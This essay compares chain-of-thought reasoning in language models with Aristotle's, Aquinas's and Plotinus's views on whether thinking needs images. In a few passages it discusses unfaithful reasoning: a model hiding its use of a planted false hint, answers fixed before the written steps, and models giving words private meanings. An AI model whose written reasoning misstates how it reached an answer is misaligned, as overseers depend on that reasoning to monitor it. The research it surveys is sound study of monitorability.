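# Whether thinking needs visible intermediate steps, in people and in language models

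## What it would mean for thinking to need images or words

People often notice pictures or silent speech as they work through a problem. Large language models (computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) often write several lines of reasoning before they answer. An intermediate step is anything that comes between the question and the answer, such as an image, a word or a state inside a machine. People disagree about what these steps contribute and whether thinking could happen without them. The dispute about human thinking is ancient. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, while Plotinus, some six centuries later, held that the thought comes first and the image after it. The dispute about language models is only a few years old, but researchers can delete or alter a model's steps and see what happens to the answer.

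A good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "necessary", which covers several claims that have little to do with one another.

### Five things a step could be doing

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, asks his readers to multiply 17 by 24. The answer doesn't simply come to mind, as it does for 2 + 2. One has to go through a sequence of steps and hold on to one partial result while working out the next. On paper the work might look like this:

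> 17 × 20 = 340
>
> 17 × 4 = 68
>
> Answer: 408

What did the first two lines do? There are at least five possibilities.

- They were a constituent of the thinking. Multiplying 17 by 24 consists in going through lines like these, and without them there is no multiplying, only a guess or a memory.
- They were a cause through their content. The thinking went on somewhere else, but it took up the numbers 340 and 68 from the lines, and other numbers would have led to another sum.
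- They gave working room. While the lines went by, the thinker did other work that the lines don't contain. Humming a tune of the same length might have served as well.
- They were an accompaniment. Some other process produced both the lines and the answer, and the lines had no effect on it, much as the noise of an engine has no effect on the wheels.
- They were a report. The answer was already there, and the lines came afterwards as an account of how one gets to 408.

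The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, finds several of these positions in the debate about inner speech, the silent talking many people do. On the common-sense view, we think by talking to ourselves, which makes inner speech a constituent of thinking. Many cognitive scientists regard language as a channel for getting thoughts in and out of the mind, so they have to say that inner speech is more or less idle. Carruthers also describes an intermediate view, which he takes from the philosopher Andy Clark. On this view, each thought occurs in some other medium, but putting it into words eases the load on memory and lets the thinker return to it later. A long train of reasoning then has words among its parts even though no single thought in it does. So whether the lines are a constituent can depend on whether one means a single thought or a long train of reasoning.

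### Every thought, some thoughts, or this kind of thinker

The strongest version of the claim is that every thought needs an intermediate step. It is also the easiest to refute, since one genuine thought without such a step would be a counterexample. Some philosophers have held the corresponding view about language, that thinking by its nature requires it, so no possible creature could think without it. Carruthers calls this conceptual necessity and contrasts it with a factual claim about how human minds happen to work.

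The claim that some thoughts need a step is far more modest. Suppose someone asks you aloud what shape the capital letter A encloses. Carruthers finds it plausible that you have to picture the letter to see that the shape is a triangle. It doesn't follow that you have to picture anything to know that Paris is the capital of France. Examples of imageless thought don't refute this claim, but its defender has to find a task that people can't do without an image.

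Another claim is that minds or machines with a certain design need images or words to think. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue that the design of present language models limits how many operations they can perform in a row before writing something down. A different design would change the limit. This kind of argument can be rigorous because engineers know how the machine works, but it has no direct implications for thinkers with another design.

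Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for any of these. One is that some concepts can't be learned without language. Carruthers points out that nobody acquires the concept of a neutrino without language, but that doesn't mean a physicist thinks in words every time she thinks about neutrinos. The other is that a thinker habitually uses words or images. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's need to "think out loud" from its propensity to do so. The distinction also applies to people, since someone who always mutters while multiplying may be able to multiply in silence.

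### How a language model writes

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information to each token's list from the lists of the tokens before it, and then the layer transforms each list separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and its whole output is one new token.

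The program then puts the new token at the end of the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's text, $M$ is one forward pass, and $\oplus$ means attaching the new token at the end. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time. Such a person would soon start to write down intermediate results. They would also do some of the calculating in their head within each ten seconds, and that part would never appear on the board.

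Why can't the model just think longer before it writes? Because the number of layers is fixed. A forward pass can do an enormous amount of work side by side, but only a limited number of operations one after another. Besides, information inside the model travels upward only. At a later token, the tenth layer can take in what the ninth layer produced for earlier tokens, but never what the fortieth produced. As Korbak and colleagues put it, the written text is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones: the model writes a token, and the next pass takes it in at the bottom. (Working systems do keep some activations from earlier passes, but only to save time. The model could recompute all of them from the tokens.)

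A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the practice standard with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The steps written before the answer, 11, are that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Wei and colleagues decided against calling this text an explanation, partly because explanations usually come after the answer.

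At first, users had to ask for a chain of thought or put a few worked examples before the question. A reasoning model writes one without being asked because of its training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes the resulting models as thinking out loud, much as Korbak and colleagues do. In its plain form, this training grades only the final answer. It shapes the chain of thought indirectly, as it does the activations, by how much the chain helps the model get the answer right, so it doesn't reward the chain for accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

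In the 17 × 24 example, if we treat each number as one token for simplicity, the model outputs 340 at the end of one forward pass and takes it as input to the next, where every layer can process it. Once 340 and 68 are both in the input, the pass that writes the answer only has to add them. If the model answers straight away, a single pass has to do both multiplications and the addition, unless the model has memorized the product. A row of dots in place of the written steps would not supply either number. But each dot does give the model some working room in the form of its own column of activations, which the model could in principle use for extra work in parallel, though not for a longer sequence of operations.

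### What each role predicts

Suppose an experimenter removes the two lines, replaces them with dots, or changes 68 to 78, and then makes the model answer at once. These are simplified versions of tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The predictions for the answer are as follows.

| Role of the lines | Lines deleted | Lines replaced by dots | 68 changed to 78 |
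|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent | No calculation; a guess or a memory at best | As with deletion | 418 |
| Cause through content | This route to 408 is lost; another may exist | As with deletion | 418 |
| Working room | Wrong, or right less often | 408 | 408 |
| Accompaniment | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| Report | 408 | 408 | 408 |

The table is less decisive than it looks, because a constituent and a cause through content differ only in what remains possible after the lines are deleted. If the model still calculates 408 without the lines, the calculation can't have consisted in them, though they may well have been a cause when they were present.

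These tests can't distinguish accompaniment from report. To do that, one would have to change the answer inside the model and see whether the lines change to match, as a report should. The lines can be a report even though they come before the answer on the page, because the model may have arrived at 408 internally before it wrote the first line. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer", and Lanham and colleagues make the general point that the order of writing doesn't prove the order of causes.

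Each result can also be interpreted in other ways. If the model answers 408 despite the 78, it may not have used the altered line, or it may have processed the line and corrected the mistake. If it answers 418, the altered line affected the answer, but the model might have reached 408 without relying on the original line. A model that fails after a row of dots may fail because its training data contained almost no text like that.

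Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, use a different scheme, which draws causal arrows between the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer. If the instruction leads to the chain and the chain leads to the answer, they call this reasoning. If the instruction leads to both but the chain doesn't lead to the answer, they call it explaining, because the model is justifying a belief it already has. The answer can also depend on both the instruction and the chain, or on neither. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, compare the last pattern to answering from memory. The scheme is useful, but it can't detect working room. Experimenters test whether the chain affects the answer by changing the chain's content, so lines that help regardless of their content would appear to have no effect.

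### Necessary steps and faithful steps

Even if the visible steps turn out to be necessary, they may not be a true account of how the answer came about. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation of a model faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. They argue for measuring faithfulness by degrees because any interpretation loses some information about the process.

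Written steps can be both faithful and idle. Suppose someone works out 17 × 24 in her head by multiplying 17 by 20 and by 4 and adding the results, then writes the two lines for her teacher. They describe what she did, but she didn't need them to get the answer. (Lanham and colleagues also allow that reasoning produced after the conclusion can be faithful.) Her neighbour remembers 408 from yesterday and writes the same two lines. His are also idle, and the arithmetic is correct, but they are unfaithful because they describe a calculation he didn't do.

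Lines that are necessary yet misleading are harder to picture. Levy and colleagues have a good example in the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number comes from multiplying the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-to-last, and so on, and adding the products: 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that computes one number at a time and has only its own list to go on can't get to 42 without the 14. But the list doesn't show the multiplying and adding, and a reader couldn't be sure from the list alone which rule produced it. If the program stores every number ten too high, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtracts ten whenever it reads one, it depends on the list just as much, but a reader who takes the list at face value gets every number wrong. A language model could in principle give ordinary English words private meanings in the same way.

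Some researchers count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps affect the conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a faithful chain's steps make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion depEnds on the stated reasoning, and that the chain discloses every critical cause. They add, less strictly, that the reasoning should be sound. In their hypothetical example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the question includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint.

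That chain fails on any definition. The girl who multiplied in her head and then wrote an exact account would also fail on this definition, because she didn't use the written lines to get her answer, but she would pass on Jacovi and Goldberg's. So when a study calls a chain of thought "unfaithful", it may mean either that the model didn't use the text to reach its answer or that the text misdescribes how the model reached it. Only the first is evidence that the model could have answered without writing the text.

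## Aristotle's argument that thinking needs images

In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), a treatise from about 350 BC, Aristotle claims that the soul never thinks without an image. The Greek word translated as "image" is *phantasma* (plural *phantasmata*). His verb for thinking, *noein*, is narrower than the English "think". It usually means grasping what something is, such as what makes a figure a triangle, so having a tune in one's head wouldn't count.

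### What a phantasma is

Phantasia, usually translated as "imagination", is the capacity by which phantasmata arise in us (*De Anima* III.3, 428a1–2; the numbers give the page, column and line of the standard Greek edition). Aristotle concludes that it is a movement produced by the activity of the senses (429a1–2). Something stays in the sense organs after we perceive, and it resembles the original perception. He reaches this definition mostly by elimination. Phantasia can't be perception, because things appear to us in dreams, when our eyes are shut. It can't be belief either, because we can call up a picture at will but can't choose what to believe. Believing that something terrible is near also frightens us at once, while imagining it leaves us as calm as people looking at a painting. Finally, the sun looks a foot across even to someone who knows that it is larger than the inhabited earth.

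In *Why Aristotle Needs Imagination*, Caston compares a phantasma to an echo rather than to a photograph we look at. A shout in a canyon reaches a listener directly and then again off the rock wall. Similarly, an object stirs the sense organs, and this stirring causes a perception and also leaves a weaker movement, the phantasma, which can act on the central sense organ later. What the phantasma is about depends on the effect it can have. Suppose someone sees a salamander, drinks half a bottle of whiskey and dreams of an immense fire-breathing dragon. The drink has altered the leftover movement, which now affects the dreamer as the sight of a dragon would. A phantasma can therefore produce an experience like seeing, but it can also play its part in thinking without any picture appearing.

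Some of Aristotle's writing sounds more pictorial than this. In *On Memory and Reminiscence* (*De Memoria*), he compares a memory to the mark of a seal. He adds that we can contemplate a memory in two ways, just as we can look at a portrait of Coriscus as a painted figure or as a likeness of Coriscus. Christopher Shields, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination*, takes phantasmata to be copies or likenesses, and finds it hard to say which picture could go with the thought that gerunds make for ungainly syntax. Caston can accept the portrait comparison, because he denies only that every use of phantasia involves viewing an image.

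These readings differ on what would count as evidence for or against Aristotle. If phantasmata are pictures in the mind's eye, one person who thinks without any picture would refute him. If Caston is right, that person is no counterexample, because their thinking could involve a phantasma they don't notice. But then finding pictures through introspection wouldn't support Aristotle either.

### The three passages

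Aristotle's best-known statement that thinking needs images is in *De Anima* III.7 (431a14–17). He says that images (phantasmata) serve the thinking soul as perceptions serve the perceiving soul, and that when the thinking soul judges them good or bad, it pursues or avoids them. "That is why," he concludes, "the soul never thinks without an image." A little later he gives the example of someone who sees a beacon moving and realizes that the enemy is coming. At other times, he says, people work out what to do from the images in their souls, just as if they were seeing the things themselves.

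In *De Anima* III.8 (432a3–14), Aristotle says that the objects of thought are in the forms of perceptible things. He concludes that nobody could learn or understand anything without perception, and that whenever we contemplate something, we must also contemplate a phantasma (image). He adds that our first concepts aren't phantasmata but don't occur without them. So unlike some later philosophers, he doesn't hold that thoughts consist of images.

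In *De Memoria* 1 (449b31–450a7), Aristotle repeats that thinking is impossible without an image (*phantasma*) and compares thinking to drawing a triangle for a geometric proof.

### The argument from where forms exist

Only III.8 contains anything close to a complete argument. Aristotle uses "form" here to mean what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. With one missing premise added, the argument is roughly as follows.

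1. Nothing exists separately from perceptible things that have size.
2. So the forms we think about exist in perceptible things. This goes for triangularity as much as for heat.
3. We can grasp such a form only in a perceptible thing or in something that stands in for one.
4. A stone can't be in the soul, but a phantasma can stand in for it, because a phantasma is like a perceived object without the matter.
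5. So whoever contemplates a form must at the same time have a phantasma.

Premise 3 is the one Aristotle doesn't state in III.8. He comes closest in III.7, where he says that the faculty of thinking thinks the forms in the phantasmata (431b2).

Without premise 3, the argument explains only why we need perception to learn. Somebody who learned a poem from a book can recite it without the book, and someone who has learned what a horse is might likewise no longer need a phantasma of one. The Persian philosopher Avicenna seems to have held that we need phantasmata only to acquire forms, as Cohoe notes in *When and Why Understanding Needs Phantasmata*. Aristotle himself says in *De Anima* II.5 that universals are in a way in the soul, which is why people can think of them whenever they want (417b). He needs to explain why having universals in the soul isn't enough for thinking, and he doesn't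 do so in III.8.

Scholars also disagree about what the phantasma contributes. Feola, in *phantasìa, imagination, noûs*, treats it as the matter of a thought and the concept as its form. If you imagine a white horse and I imagine a black one, we both think of the same thing, horse. On this reading, the phantasma is part of each act of thinking. Cohoe denies that it is any part of understanding, because one image of a triangle can serve for thoughts about figures, areas or lines. That objection isn't decisive, because the same bronze could become any of several statues and each would still be made of it.

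### The triangle

A phantasma is always of something particular, with a certain size and shape. How can it help anyone think about all triangles? Aristotle's answer in *De Memoria* is that geometers face the same situation whenever they draw. Cohoe works through the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Draw a triangle ABC, extend the side BC to a point D, and draw a line CE from C parallel to AB. Because the lines are parallel,

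$$\angle ACE = \angle BAC, \qquad \angle ECD = \angle ABC.$$

The three angles at C together make up the straight line BCD, so

$$\angle BAC + \angle ABC + \angle ACB = \angle ACE + \angle ECD + \angle ACB = \text{two right angles}.$$

The side AB must have some length in the drawing, perhaps three centimetres, but no step of the proof uses it. Aristotle thinks something similar happens in all such thinking. If the object has size but no definite size, we picture it with a definite size and ignore that size. If it has no size at all, we still picture something with size, but don't think of the object as having size. But someone who draws a triangle with two equal sides, and relies on their being equal, hasn't proved anything about triangles in general.

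The comparison explains how a particular image can serve a general thought, but it doesn't prove that a general thought must have one. Aristotle takes that claim as given at the start of the passage, and he leaves for another occasion the question of why we can't think of anything apart from what is extended or in time.

Cohoe draws a stronger argument from the geometry. Understanding the theorem requires grasping why it is true, not just remembering it, and the added parallel line makes the reason visible. This is convincing when applied to Greek geometers, who had no abstract notation for proofs and worked with lettered diagrams. But a student today can prove the theorem with coordinates and algebra. The student may still need to see or imagine symbols, but these don't look like a triangle, and Cohoe doubts that picturing just a word would satisfy Aristotle.

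### Thoughts without parts

To think that the diagonal of a square is incommensurate with its side, we have to combine two concepts, and we can combine them wrongly. In III.6, Aristotle contrasts this with thinking of something simple, such as what a thing is, which can't be false because it involves no combining. In *Metaphysics* Theta 10 (1051b24–25), he compares thinking of something simple to making contact. As Caston explains, such acts either succeed or don't happen at all. This is intuitive thought, which grasps its object at once, whereas discursive thought moves from one item to the next, as in an argument.

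A thought without steps can still involve an image. In De Anima III.8, Aristotle says that we have the thought and the image (phantasma) at the same time, so the image isn't an earlier stage on the way to the thought. He also says that we can think of a length as a whole, in an undivided time (430b), and an image of the whole length could be present throughout. Plotinus, by contrast, later put intuitive thought before any image.

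The best evidence that intuitive thought needs an image (phantasma) is the remark about "first concepts" at the end of III.8. Cohoe takes these to be the simple concepts of III.6. On his reading, even simple concepts don't occur without images, at least when they are concepts of perceptible things. Other scholars think Aristotle means the most general concepts, or those closest to perception. The disagreement matters less if one follows the manuscripts behind J. A. Smith's translation, in which Aristotle says that our other concepts involve images too. Caston also holds that even the simplest conception depends on phantasia.

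Against this, Aristotle doesn't mention phantasmata anywhere in III.4–6, where he explains what such thinking is. He also allows in III.6 for objects without matter. The argument of III.8 doesn't apply to them, because it starts from forms that exist in perceptible things.

### How much thinking the claim covers

Most scholars take Aristotle to mean that all human understanding needs phantasmata. This reading goes back at least to Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator of about 200 AD. It implies that human understanding needs a body, because Aristotle says early in *De Anima* (I.1, 403a8–10) that if thinking is a kind of phantasia, or doesn't occur without it, then thinking can't occur without a body.

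Cohoe argues that only some understanding needs phantasmata. In III.7, the words "that is why" follow a remark about judging things good or bad and then pursuing or avoiding them. That remark explains why we need phantasmata to decide what to do, since deciding whether to eat this pizza now requires envisaging this pizza. It wouldn't explain why anyone needs a phantasma to think about prime numbers. In III.8, Aristotle can't mean that literally nothing exists apart from things with size, because he argues in the *Metaphysics* for a god who has none. Cohoe concludes that Aristotle is talking about physical things and what we abstract from them, and that his conclusion about phantasmata applies only to thinking about those.

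There is further support for this at the end of III.7 (431b17–19). Aristotle asks whether a mind that isn't itself separate from size can think of anything that is, and puts off the answer. That would be an odd thing to do if he had just ruled it out. (The chapter may be a collection of loose notes, though, so its order is weak evidence.)

*De Memoria* is harder to fit with Cohoe's reading. Aristotle states the claim there without restriction, and he includes objects that have no size and objects that aren't in time. Cohoe replies that the form of a horse isn't in time either, so Aristotle need not have divine beings in mind. That is possible, but nothing in the passage suggests that the claim is limited in this way. Cohoe seems right about III.7 and has a good case on III.8, but *De Memoria* supports the common reading.

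Both sides have to make an exception for god. Aristotle's god does nothing but think, yet he has no body and so can't have images (phantasmata). Caston, who otherwise holds that all thought depends on images, grants this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same conclusion. So Aristotle can't believe that thinking by nature requires images. His claim must be about human beings, and it needs a reason based on how they are made.

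Aristotle argues in III.4 that the human mind has no bodily organ. He points out that a very loud noise leaves us less able to hear, but thinking about something highly intelligible makes us better at thinking about easier things. In III.5 he describes a mind that is separable from the body, immortal and eternal. If thinking needs phantasmata, and these are movements in the sense organs, it is unclear what such a mind could think with after the body dies.

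Defenders of the common reading can reconcile III.4 with it fairly easily, since a mind with no organ of its own may still depend on what the sense organs supply. III.5 is harder to reconcile. Some readers think it is about a divine mind, which would make it the same exception as before. Cohoe leaves III.5 aside because scholars disagree so much about it. His reading still allows a human mind to think of immaterial things without a body, though Aristotle never describes how that would work.

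### Aquinas's two observations

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas holds in the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 84, article 7) that in this life we can't understand anything without turning to phantasms, his word for phantasmata. He cites the sentence from III.7 that Cohoe restricts to practical thinking. He also argues for the missing premise. The proper object of the human intellect, he says, is the nature of a material thing, and such a nature exists only in individuals, as the nature of stone does in this or that stone. To know it completely and truly, we must know it as existing in an individual, and we grasp individuals through the senses and imagination.

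This may be a good account of complete knowledge, but it doesn't follow that someone needs an image of a stone to have the passing thought that stones are heavy. Aquinas holds that we need images even to think about God, of whom there are no phantasms, because he thinks we understand incorporeal things by comparing them with bodies. *What Is an Intellectual “Turn”?* (Scarpelli Cory, 2013) collects texts in which he exempts the soul after death, so for him too the need for images comes from having a body.

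Aquinas supports the claim with two observations that anyone could check. The first is that people can no longer think about things they used to understand when an injury disturbs their imagination, as in frenzy, or their memory, as in lethargy. Aquinas reasons that the intellect has no bodily organ, so a bodily injury couldn't hinder it unless it needed some other power that does have one.

This is better evidence than the argument about learning, because it concerns knowledge that the person already has. If it holds, it counts against Avicenna. But it depends on the premise that the intellect has no organ, and anyone who thinks that the brain does the understanding can say that the injury damaged the understanding directly. Even with the premise, an injury can interfere with thinking without removing anything that thinking needs. Drunkenness and rage also stop people from using their knowledge,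 as Cohoe points out in discussing Aristotle, but that doesn't make sobriety or calm a component of thought. Frenzy disrupts attention and judgment as well as imagination, so showing that images are necessary would require a person who had lost only imagery and could no longer think.

The other observation is that when we try to understand something, we form phantasms to serve as examples, and when we want to help someone else understand, we offer examples so that they can form their own phantasms. Most people will recognize this. But it shows only that examples help people who are trying to understand, often with difficulty, and not that they would fail without examples or still need them once they have understood.

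Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas means forming examples when he writes of turning to phantasms. Robert Pasnau thinks he does. Scarpelli Cory argues that the turn is the constant dependence of concepts on the phantasms they came from, which directs our attention to individual things whether or not we look for an example. If so, the examples we notice ourselves forming are at most a sign of this dependence, and their absence wouldn't show that it had ended.

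## Plotinus's argument that thought comes before its image

Aquinas observed that people lose the use of what they know when an injury disturbs their imagination, and he inferred that thinking needs images. Plotinus had considered much the same case in the *Enneads* a thousand years earlier, but he held that such people go on thinking and have lost only the means of noticing it.

Plotinus taught in Rome in the third century AD. The *Enneads* are his collected treatises, which his student Porphyry arranged in six groups of nine. IV.3.30, for example, is chapter 30 of the third treatise in the fourth group.

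### Intellect and the reasoning soul

Plotinus distinguishes Intellect (*nous*) from soul. Intellect is a divine mind that thinks all the forms, such as justice and beauty, at once. Stanbury (2019) explains in *The Metaphysical Origin of the Principles of Logical Thought* that Intellect never learns, because a mind that learns must have been ignorant before. Discursive thought (*dianoia*), by contrast, belongs to soul. On the usual reading, Plotinus also believes that the highest part of each human soul never comes down into the body and always thinks as Intellect does.

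Aristotle's argument in *De Anima* III.8 starts from the claim that the forms we think about exist in perceptible things. Plotinus follows Plato in denying this, so the argument gives him no reason to believe that grasping a form requires an image.

He also argues that Intellect can't think by means of images, which Emilsson (1991), in *Plotinus on the Objects of Thought*, reads as an answer to sceptics. Suppose Intellect had only an image of justice. To know that the image was of justice, it would have to refer to justice itself. If it could do that, it would already have justice itself and wouldn't need the image. If it couldn't, it might be mistaken, and Plotinus assumes that a perfect mind can't be. He concludes that Intellect must have the forms themselves and is identical with them.

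Anyone who doubts that there is a perfect mind can reject this conclusion, but the point about recognizing what an image is an image of applies to people too. Cohoe noted that one picture of a triangle can serve for several different thoughts. Adding a second picture wouldn't settle which thought someone was having, so a thought must involve more than an image. Aristotle could accept that without accepting that a thought can occur with no image at all.

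### How we remember a thought

Plotinus takes up that question while discussing memory. In IV.3.29, he argues that memory belongs to the image-making power of the soul. A sensation ends in an image, and we remember the thing for as long as the image lasts. Memory can't belong to the power of reasoning, he says, because the best reasoners aren't the people who remember best. This leaves unclear how we remember our thoughts, which don't come from the senses.

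In IV.3.30, Plotinus first considers that an image might accompany every act of thinking. The image could then outlast the act, and we would remember the thought through it. This is close to Aristotle's claim that there is no thinking without a phantasma. Plotinus doesn't refute it, and says only that if it is false, we need another explanation of how we remember thoughts. Even if every thought has an image, the image may come after the thought. In Stephen MacKenna's translation it accompanies the thought, but in Gordon Clark's, in *ΦΑΝΤΑΣΙΑ in Plotinus* (1942), it "follows upon" the thought.

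Plotinus introduces the other explanation with a "perhaps". It has four steps.

1. A thought has no parts and stays within, so we don't notice it.
2. A *logos* goes with the thought, unfolds it and brings it to the image-making power.
3. The logos shows the thought there as if in a mirror.
4. The image-making power takes in what the logos shows. That is how we become aware of the thought, and we remember it because what the power has taken in lasts.

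Plotinus concludes that thinking is different from perceiving that we think. The soul is always thinking, but we are aware of it only when a thought reaches the image-making power, which also has to handle what comes from the senses.

The image therefore explains our awareness and memory of a thought, but has no part in producing it. In the example of 17 × 24, the image would be a report of thinking already done. But if we retain thoughts through the image-making power, anyone who adds 68 to a remembered 340 depends on an image from earlier in the calculation. Plotinus doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from what he says about memory.

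What appears in the mirror could be words rather than a picture. The term here is *logos*, which can mean speech, an account or a shaping principle. MacKenna translates it as "Reason-Principle", while Clark has "verbal formula" and A. H. Armstrong has "verbal expression". If Clark and Armstrong are right, the result is closer to inner speech than to something seen. Hendrix (2015), in *Plotinus and the Artistic Imagination*, adds that this logos doesn't have to be pronounced in words. According to Lortie (2010), in *Intuition et pensée discursive*, intuition grasps the whole object at once, and the logos changes its form by putting it into propositions that set out its attributes one after another. This reading fits the verb "unfold" and Plotinus's wide use of *phantasia*, which Clark finds applied to opinions and fears as well as to things we can see.

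### The broken mirror and the absorbed reader

Plotinus uses the mirror again in I.4.10, part of a treatise on happiness. He has just argued that a wise man who loses consciousness through illness is still wise, and he now has to explain how wisdom can be active when the man is unaware of it. When a mirror is in place, he says, an image appears in it. If someone takes the mirror away, everything that would have produced the image is still there. In the same way, when the soul is calm, images of our thinking appear in it, and we perceive that we think. When a disturbance of the body shatters the mirror, Plotinus says, thinking goes on without any image.

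A mirror reflects a face with no noticeable delay, so the comparison treats the thought as the cause of the image without requiring any time to pass between them.

Plotinus and Aquinas can both explain why a delirious geometer can't give the proof he gave last week. Aquinas would say that the geometer no longer understands it, and Plotinus that he still understands it but can't access that understanding. The comparison with a mirror makes Plotinus's explanation look better supported than it is. When a real mirror breaks, we can look directly at the face and see that it is still there. But if we are aware of our thoughts only through the mirror, we can't check whether they are still there when it breaks.

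In this chapter, Plotinus also seems to claim that even reasoning in steps can go on without images. MacKenna's translation has "Reason and the Intellectual-Principle" acting without a picture, and the word he translates as "Reason" is *dianoia*, Plotinus's usual term for discursive thought. But if images are what allow us to remember the earlier steps, it is hard to see how we could reason in steps without them.

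His other evidence comes from ordinary life. Someone absorbed in a book is often unaware of reading, and a man acting bravely doesn't think about his bravery. Plotinus also suggests that being aware of an activity tends to weaken it. MacKenna calls the reader "quite unconscious", which is too strong. In Guthrie's translation, and in the version Caluori quotes in a review of Hutchinson's *Plotinus on Consciousness*, the claim is only that we aren't necessarily conscious *that we are reading*. Caluori explains that the reader lacks second-order awareness, the awareness of one's own awareness.

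This makes the example true to life but weakens it as evidence for thinking without images. The absorbed reader sees the words and may vividly picture the scene. Afterwards she can say what happened in the chapter, so by Plotinus's account of memory her image-making power must have been active. She is a good example of someone who thinks without noticing it, but an opponent who holds that all thinking needs images can accept this example.

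### Craftsmen and Egyptian signs

In IV.3.18, Plotinus asks whether souls reason before they enter bodies and after they leave them. He answers that reasoning belongs to life in the body, where the soul is perplexed and weaker. Craftsmen deliberate when they run into a difficulty, and otherwise work by skill alone. He expects the objection that souls that never reason can hardly be rational. One reply is that they could deliberate well if they needed to, but Plotinus prefers to say that "reasoning" can also mean a settled activity that flows from Intellect without doubt or inquiry. Souls in that state don't need speech either, and he adds that even in this life we can often tell from people's eyes what they haven't said.

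Ordinary experience supports the remark about craftsmen. A carpenter who has cut hundreds of joints doesn't go through the considerations a beginner must, and may work better for it. So not every intelligent act requires deliberate steps, which is evidence against the view that intelligence consists in working things out step by step. But the carpenter may have needed those steps while learning. The carpenter also looks at the wood the whole time, so the example isn't evidence against Aristotle, who could point to the carpenter's perceptions and images.

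In V.8.6, Plotinus uses Egyptian temple carvings to illustrate thinking without steps. The wise men of Egypt, he says, carved one picture for each thing instead of using letters, which stand for sounds and spell out the propositions of an argument. In MacKenna's translation, this showed how "the Supreme goes forth". A review of Sara Rappe's *Reading Neoplatonism* has the clearer wording that they "manifested the non-discursiveness of the intelligible world". Plotinus means that each piece of such knowledge is a single whole, and that a more spread-out version, which looks for causes, comes later.

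Hieroglyphs represent sounds as well as things, and scholars often say that Plotinus misunderstood them. Stephen Clark (2010), in *How to Become Unconscious*, defends him, arguing that the Egyptians took the signs to be more than ciphers and even equated some of them with gods. Clark may be right about their religious meaning, but Egyptian scribes still wrote sentences with them. Plotinus's comparison still works despite his mistake, since a map shows the positions of twenty towns at once, whereas a written description has to give them in some order. But it is only a comparison, and it uses a picture to explain a kind of thinking that is supposed to do without pictures.

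### Whether intuitive thought has the structure of a statement

Scholars have argued for decades about whether the thought of Intellect is like a map, which is complex without being a statement. A proposition is the content of a statement, for instance that justice is beautiful, and it normally ascribes something to a subject. A. C. Lloyd argued in about 1970 that Intellect's thought contains no propositions. Richard Sorabji attacked this view in 1982, and Lloyd defended it more fully in 1986.

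The most important passage is in V.5.1, where Plotinus denies that the objects of Intellect are premises, axioms or "sayables" (*lekta*, the Stoic term for what a statement expresses). If they were, he argues, they would refer to other things and so wouldn't be the things themselves. Stanbury takes this to rule out any distinction between subject and predicate in Intellect, and cites Lloyd in support. But Plotinus also calls Intellect "one-many", so it must have some complexity.

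According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* of Emilsson's *Plotinus on Intellect* (2008), Lloyd denies that Intellect is complex and concludes that its thought isn't propositional, while Sorabji accepts that it is complex and concludes that its thought is propositional. But Sorabji doesn't think Intellect draws inferences. He thinks its propositions are more like definitions of the forms, which it knows without deriving them from anything. Mark Alfino joined the debate with an article on whether non-propositional thought is possible.

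Emilsson thinks that Lloyd and Sorabji both wrongly assume that whatever is complex must be discursive. Stern-Gillet (2008), in another review of *Plotinus on Intellect*, reports Emilsson's comparison with sight, in which we see many things in a landscape and their positions together, without using sentences. Clark remarks that few of us can see more than seven or eight sheep as a group, though angels presumably can. Emilsson concludes that Intellect's thought is complex and made up of something like concepts, but not organized as propositions are. He is more cautious about V.5.1, where he suggests that Plotinus may be denying only that Intellect thinks through representations such as sentences, not that its thought has propositional structure. Stern-Gillet notes that Emilsson never fully explains what he means by a proposition, which makes it hard to say how far he is from Sorabji.

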